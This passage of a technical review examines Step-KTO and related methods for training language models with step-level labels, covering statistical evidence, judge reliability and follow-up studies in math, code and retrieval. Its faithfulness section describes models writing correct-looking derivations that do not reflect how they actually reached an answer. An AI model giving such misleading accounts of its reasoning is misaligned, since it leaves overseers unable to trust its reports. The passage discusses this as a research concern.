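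The evidence for Step-KTO is stronger across all the models together. It beat KTO in eight of the nine Pass@1 comparisons and tied in the other, and did the same on Maj@8. These comparisons are not independent, since they come from just three pairs of final models, each tested on three sets of problems. If they were independent and the two methods equally good, the chance of Step-KTO winning all eight untied comparisons on either measure would be 1 in 256. Over all the problems, Step-KTO solved 36 more than KTO out of 1,710 attempts, with an unpaired standard error of about 26. These results are consistent with either a small real benefit or none.

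Even if the gain is real, its cause is uncertain. When a solution's final answer is correct, the step term pushes most steps in the same direction as the outcome term, so it also acts like a stronger training signal overall. One could test whether this explains the gain by giving every step the same label as the final answer. If accuracy rose just as much, the judgments about individual steps would not be the cause. Lin and colleagues don't report this test, a version trained on step labels alone, or a comparison between different sources of step labels.

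The last of these matters because the labels may be poor. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models find the first wrong step in a solution. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which labels the steps in Step-KTO, found it in 35.4% of flawed solutions to MATH problems and wrongly reported an error in 24.4% of correct ones. It had no reference solution in that test. In Step-KTO it sees the correct solution, which should help, but no one has measured how much.

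### Wrong steps in solutions with correct answers

Step-KTO was also meant to reduce the number of solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. To measure this, Lin and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, look for the first error in each of the 8B model's MATH-500 solutions that had a correct final answer. It found errors in 27.3% of these solutions from the starting model. After three rounds, the share was 21.1% with KTO and 19.9% with Step-KTO.

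Most of the improvement thus came without step labels. This agrees with the finding of Uesato and colleagues that outcome labels carry some information about the quality of steps. The remaining 1.2-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points.

The percentages also don't show how many solutions are involved. Lin and colleagues don't say whether QwQ checked the greedy solutions or the sampled ones, but all seven published percentages match a whole number of flagged greedy solutions, which would happen by chance about once in 5,000 times. If QwQ checked the greedy solutions, the counts are as follows.

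| Round | KTO: correct answers | KTO: flagged as flawed | Step-KTO: correct answers | Step-KTO: flagged as flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 267 | 73 (27.3%) | 267 | 73 (27.3%) |
| M1 | 281 | 69 (24.6%) | 297 | 68 (22.9%) |
| M2 | 297 | 67 (22.6%) | 318 | 66 (20.8%) |
| M3 | 303 | 64 (21.1%) | 316 | 63 (19.9%) |

In every round, Step-KTO has only one fewer flagged solution than KTO. The flagged share of its correct answers is lower almost entirely because it has more correct answers. On one reading, the step labels did nothing to remove flawed solutions. The two methods were equally accurate when KTO had trained for two rounds and Step-KTO for one. Each solved 297 problems, and QwQ flagged 67 of KTO's solutions and 68 of Step-KTO's.

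On the more favourable reading, Step-KTO got 13 more answers right without adding any flawed solutions. That would be a good result, because the additional problems are probably harder than average, and harder problems tend to have more flawed solutions. Among solutions with correct answers, Zheng and colleagues' expert annotators found errors in 3.5% for the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH.

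Both readings fit the counts. The weak effect on flawed solutions is also to be expected because the labelling instruction is lenient, so few steps in a solution with a correct answer would get a negative label.

### How reliable the error counts are

QwQ also makes mistakes, and ProcessBench gives an idea of how many. The benchmark consists of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step or found no error. Three experts had to agree on each solution, which excluded about 30% of the candidates. On a flawed solution, a model is correct only if it identifies the exact step the experts marked.

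On the MATH part, Zheng and colleagues had QwQ check each solution eight times and took the majority verdict. This verdict correctly located the first error in 78.1% of the flawed solutions and accepted 79.3% of the correct ones. With a single check using greedy decoding, the figures dropped to 58.6% and 54.2%. Lin and colleagues used the ProcessBench prompt but do not report how many times they had each solution checked.

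Even the better figures imply that QwQ wrongly flags about one sound solution in five. At that rate, it would flag about 21% of a set of solutions with no errors, which is close to the final rates for both KTO and Step-KTO. The false-alarm rate may well be lower on these solutions, but the 19.9% still cannot be taken as the true share of flawed solutions, and these data are not a safe basis for estimating how many wrong steps remain.

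False alarms and missed errors can also hide a real difference. If QwQ's eight-vote accuracies are the same for both models' solutions, a true gap of 2 points would appear as about 1.2. So the measurement can't rule out a modest benefit from the step labels.

Lin and colleagues also do not separate errors that a solution needed to reach its answer, as in the face-mask problem, from slips that it corrected. QwQ correctly flagged the 121 in the perfect-squares example, but the solution corrected that slip itself and never relied on it. A human check of the 60 or so flagged solutions from each model would have been feasible and would have answered much of this.

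### Correct steps and faithful reasoning

Lin and colleagues present Step-KTO as a way toward interpretable and trustworthy reasoning. They warn that models trained only on outcomes can reach correct answers for the wrong reasons, which makes their solution paths unfaithful. However, the experiments do not measure whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer, because QwQ is given only the finished text.

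A solution can be correct without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. The model may settle on an answer by some shortcut and then write a flawless derivation that doesn't show how it got there. A solution can also be faithful but wrong, when the model makes a mistake, relies on it, and writes it down.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) gives evidence that the gap exists in practice. It estimates how much each written step affects a model's final answer and finds that many steps have almost no effect, including about 35% of those in one large model, Kimi-K2.6. Across the models studied, most of these steps were intermediate calculations, which a checker can confirm as correct. A label of 1 on such a step would reward the policy for writing it, whether or not the policy used it.

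One would have to alter reasoning steps and see whether the answer changes, both before and after training, or use a similar intervention, to find out whether Step-KTO makes reasoning more faithful. Rewarding correct steps may make models depend on them more, or it may teach models to write more convincing derivations of answers they reach in some other way. The published error rates would look the same in either case.

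## What other researchers found with step-level labels

Other groups have since trained language models with KTO on step labels, in mathematics, programming and question answering. Of the first three studies discussed here, only the one on programming adds an outcome term to a step term, as Step-KTO does. The other two are weaker evidence about Step-KTO than they first appear.

### No gain in mathematics

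Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, used Step-KTO as a baseline for a training method of their own. They state that the Step-KTO loss "does not improve performance", but the loss in their appendix differs from the one Lin and colleagues published. Leaving out the constant $\beta$, it is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma\big(\pm(r_\theta(x,s_k) - z_0)\big)$$

with a plus sign for a step labelled correct and a minus sign for one labelled incorrect. This is a step loss with no outcome term. It also uses the same symbol $z_0$ for steps and whole answers, whereas Step-KTO has a separate reference point for steps.

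Wang and colleagues report no scores for this loss. They replaced it with a variant that treats correct solutions exactly as KTO does. For a wrong solution, the variant computes KTO's value from all the steps but blocks the gradient through the steps labelled correct, so training lowers the probability of only the faulty steps. The scores they list under Step-KTO appear to come from this variant.

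The next table shows the initial push each loss gives an intermediate step. The figures follow from the formulas with $\beta = 0.1$, all weights equal to 1, and the policy identical to the reference model.

| Final answer | Step label | Step-KTO, step terms summed | Step-only loss in *PIPA* | Variant in *PIPA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Good | 0 | +0.025 | 0 |
| Wrong | Bad | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
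| Right | Good | +0.050 | +0.025 | +0.025 |

The variant pushes each of these steps in the same direction as Step-KTO but half as strongly, which adjusting the learning rate can offset. So if Step-KTO sums its step terms, the variant is a reasonable approximation of it early in training. The step-only loss is less similar to Step-KTO because it reinforces the good steps of failed solutions.

Wang and colleagues trained on existing solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, in which a tree search had assigned each step a value between −1 and 1. In wrong solutions, they labelled a step correct if its value was at least 0.5. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one from DeepSeek and one from Qwen, for one pass over this fixed data. The accuracies below are in percent. "Paired" data has one wrong solution for every correct one, and "all" also includes the remaining wrong solutions.

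| Data | Test | DeepSeek, KTO | DeepSeek, step variant | Qwen, KTO | Qwen, step variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | GSM8K | 76.72 | 75.44 | 62.47 | 62.47 |
| Paired | MATH | 47.38 | 47.38 | 46.53 | 45.64 |
| All | GSM8K | 76.04 | 76.81 | 64.44 | 64.14 |
| All | MATH | 46.72 | 46.98 | 47.08 | 45.64 |

In eight comparisons, the step variant scored higher than KTO in two, lower in four and the same in two, and its average was 0.4 points lower. With 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and 5,000 in MATH, no single difference exceeds 1.5 standard errors.

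The step labels contained useful information. PIPA trains an extra output that estimates, at each token, how likely the current step is to be correct. Across PIPA's two versions, adding step labels raised accuracy on MATH in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, but lowered accuracy on GSM8K in five of eight.

Wang and colleagues labelled every step of a correct solution as correct, so their labels could not identify the errors that motivated Step-KTO, which are wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer.

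### Functions as steps, unit tests as labels

In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the combined loss to programming and called the method STEP-KTODER. Code has no standard unit for a step, so they used the function. A larger code model rewrote reference solutions as several functions and generated unit tests for each. The policy then filled in the function bodies eight times per problem. To label a function, the researchers ran its tests with it inserted into the reference program, so that a mistake in another generated function could not make it fail. The outcome label came from the problem's original tests.

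These labels locate faults well. In failed programs with both good and bad functions, replacing the bad ones with their reference versions repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of good functions repaired 1.2%.

STEP-KTODER divides the step loss by the number of functions, so in a program with three functions, each function's label starts with a third of the outcome label's influence. If Step-KTO averages its step terms, the two losses work alike.

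Nechnech and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model three times with outcome-only KTO and three times with STEP-KTODER. On BigCodeBench Hard, the mean share of problems solved was 0.113 with outcome-only KTO and 0.128 with STEP-KTODER. On LiveCodeBench, the means were 0.109 and 0.123. STEP-KTODER scored higher in all three runs on both benchmarks, but the means on five other benchmarks differed by at most 0.002.

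The scores are consistent with test sets of 148 problems for BigCodeBench Hard and 268 for LiveCodeBench, so the gains amount to about two and four problems, respectively. With three other models, each trained once, STEP-KTODER solved one more problem than KTO on each benchmark. For the smallest model, the published relative gain of 11.5% corresponds to a rise from 9 problems to 10.

These gains are small but all in the same direction, and the repeated runs make luck in training a less likely cause. Lin and colleagues' results come from single runs, so they lack this check. Every repeated run used the same problems, so the repeats don't show how the gain would carry over to other problems.

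### Which step labels helped

Nechnech and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with parts of the method removed or replaced. Each row below shows the score from a single run, followed in brackets by the number of problems solved, calculated from that score.

| Training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.101 (15) | 0.100 (27) |
| Outcome-only KTO | 0.115 (17) | 0.116 (31) |
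| Step labels only | 0.100 (15) | 0.112 (30) |
| Combined loss | 0.128 (19) | 0.127 (34) |
| Combined loss without conflicting labels | 0.115 (17) | 0.119 (32) |
| Combined loss, labels from GPT-5.4 mini | 0.095 (14) | 0.112 (30) |

Step labels alone did slightly worse than outcome labels alone. This fits what Wang and colleagues report about their step-only loss, but it cannot explain their whole result, because the variant they used instead kept the outcome label and still did not beat KTO.

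The row without conflicting labels suggests another reason. Labels conflict when a program passes although one of its functions fails, or fails although all its tested functions pass. Removing these cases lowered the score on BigCodeBench Hard to KTO's. The remaining data still separated good functions from bad ones within failed programs, which is the only kind of information that the labels in *PIPA* add. So step labels may help mainly by marking faults in solutions that pass the outcome check, but the evidence is a difference of two problems in one run.

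In one of the conflicts, the policy's program for a scheduling problem passed all the original tests, but one function computed a maximum without including the number of tasks, so it would return too small an answer for some inputs. Only the function's own tests caught the mistake. The face-mask solution is a comparable case in mathematics, though a judge that followed Step-KTO's lenient instruction would accept it.

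Another experiment is relevant to loss aversion, which Lin and colleagues say their value function embodies. Nechnech and colleagues normally set all the weights $\lambda$ to 1. When they raised the weight on failed programs to 2.5, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for loss aversion, the number of LiveCodeBench problems solved fell from 34 to 13. When they instead raised the weight on failed functions, the number solved fell by one on BigCodeBench Hard and did not fall on LiveCodeBench.

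### When a language model supplies the labels

In the last row of the table, the step labels came from GPT-5.4 mini instead of from running the unit tests. The model read each function and its tests, then predicted whether the function would pass. On a sample of 88,469 functions, its predictions matched the actual results 73.2% of the time. It was strongly biased towards predicting failure, correctly identifying 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones. Training on its labels gave a lower score on BigCodeBench Hard than using no step labels.

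Step-KTO also uses a language model as its judge, but this judge probably has the opposite bias. It receives the correct solution and a lenient instruction, so it should miss errors more often than it raises false alarms. It did so on ProcessBench even without the correct solution.

False alarms and missed errors affect training differently. A false alarm trains the model against a good step. If the judge misses an error in a solution with a correct answer, the step label repeats the outcome label, and the training resembles outcome-only KTO. In a failed solution, a missed error weakens or cancels the penalty on the step at fault. Lenient labels are therefore more likely to shrink the benefit of Step-KTO than to make it perform worse than KTO, which is consistent with the small gains that Lin and colleagues measured. To test this explanation, experts would need to check a sample of the judge's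 labels and count false alarms and missed errors separately.

### Question answering with retrieval

*PRO-Step* reports the least favourable result for KTO. Its task is question answering with retrieved documents, and a step is usually a search or an answer. Average exact match (the percentage of answers identical to the reference) over five benchmarks was 28.0 with KTO, 30.2 with supervised fine-tuning on the better steps, and 34.5 with DPO on pairs of steps. The paper concludes that pairwise contrast is essential for this kind of training.

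The description of this KTO training doesn't mention an outcome term, and the quality of the final answers affected only which steps were selected. The experiment is therefore more like the step-only programming run than Step-KTO.

The data also suited DPO better. Each pair contained two alternative next steps, one of which had scored higher. According to the text, KTO used labels for correctness, but according to the list of training settings, the higher-scoring steps were labeled desirable and the others undesirable. If the settings are right, some sound steps were labeled undesirable because the alternative was better, even though KTO does not compare the two. KTO's learning rate was also a quarter of the other methods' rate. Either difference could account for part of the gap.

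With DPO, judgments about steps did help. Exact match was 32.7 when only final answers determined the pairs and 34.5 when the PRM's verdicts also counted. But the benefit depended on the PRM's weight in the score. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced exact match to 31.4, which is lower than without the PRM.

KTO can also use information about steps without labeling each one right or wrong. In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted segments of reasoning into 15 types, such as retrieval and self-verification. They kept the ordinary KTO loss but gave a segment more weight if the transition from the previous segment's type to its own was typical of reasoning with the same overall label. The overall label still determines whether training makes a segment more or less likely, and the weight affects how strongly. With this method, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 37.3%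 of NQ-Open's factual questions correctly, compared with 35.5% with plain KTO.

### Process rewards in reinforcement learning

Step-KTO samples solutions at the start of each round and then trains on fixed labels. The main alternative, online reinforcement learning, samples and scores new solutions throughout training. A common online method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of solutions to one problem. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable.

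Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO cannot distinguish between solutions with the same outcome. Process rewards let it do so. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) gives each step its own process reward and adds the outcome reward to the last step. A step's return is the sum of its own reward and all later rewards, so an early step shares in the credit for what follows. In Step-KTO, by contrast, a step's label enters only the loss term for that step.

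A wrong solution can earn a high process reward if its steps look good. To address this, *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the wrong solutions to each problem and subtracts their average process score from each one's score. The scores then rank the wrong solutions without rewarding them as a group. Step-KTO has no such correction, and its step terms reward every step labelled good, whether or not the final answer is right.

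It is hard to tell how much step rewards improve on outcome rewards. *PRO-Step* compares two existing systems on its five benchmarks. Search-R1, which learned from rewards for final answers, reached an exact match score of 32.0, and StepSearch, which learned from rewards for steps, reached 33.2. The two systems were trained on different data, so the step rewards may not have caused the difference.

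A larger gain comes from Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*. They report 12.9% higher test accuracy than with GRPO, using no step labels and no PRM. Their process reward is $\tilde r_{i,t}$, which is $\beta$ times the implied reward of solution $i$ up to token $t$. They add it to GRPO's advantage after subtracting the group's average at the same position:

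$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} + \big(\tilde r_{i,t} - \text{mean}(\tilde r_t)\big)$$

Here $R_i$ is the outcome reward. Wu and colleagues treat the implied reward as a signal of which parts of a solution are good. The only outside judgment they use is the check of the final answer, so their result does not show that labels for individual steps are worth collecting.

Reinforcement learning can also train the judge, as Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed at Meta in *STEPWISER*. The group, which included two of Step-KTO's authors, labelled each step by sampling 16 continuations from it and measuring how often these reached the right answer. The judge learned to reason about a step before giving a verdict, and earned a reward whenever the verdict matched the label. When good and bad labels were not balanced, one version's average score on ProcessBench fell from 60.5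 to 47.9, because the judge came to accept too many faulty steps.

Xiong and colleagues used the judge to choose the best of several correct solutions for supervised fine-tuning, and did not train the policy itself by online reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on solutions chosen with the best version of the judge scored 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 76.6% when the researchers selected solutions by final answer alone. The difference is 14 problems, about as large and as uncertain as Step-KTO's lead over KTO on the same benchmark. Labelling the steps to train the judge took roughly 14 days on eight A100 processors, whereas Step-KTO only has to prompt an existing model for its labels.
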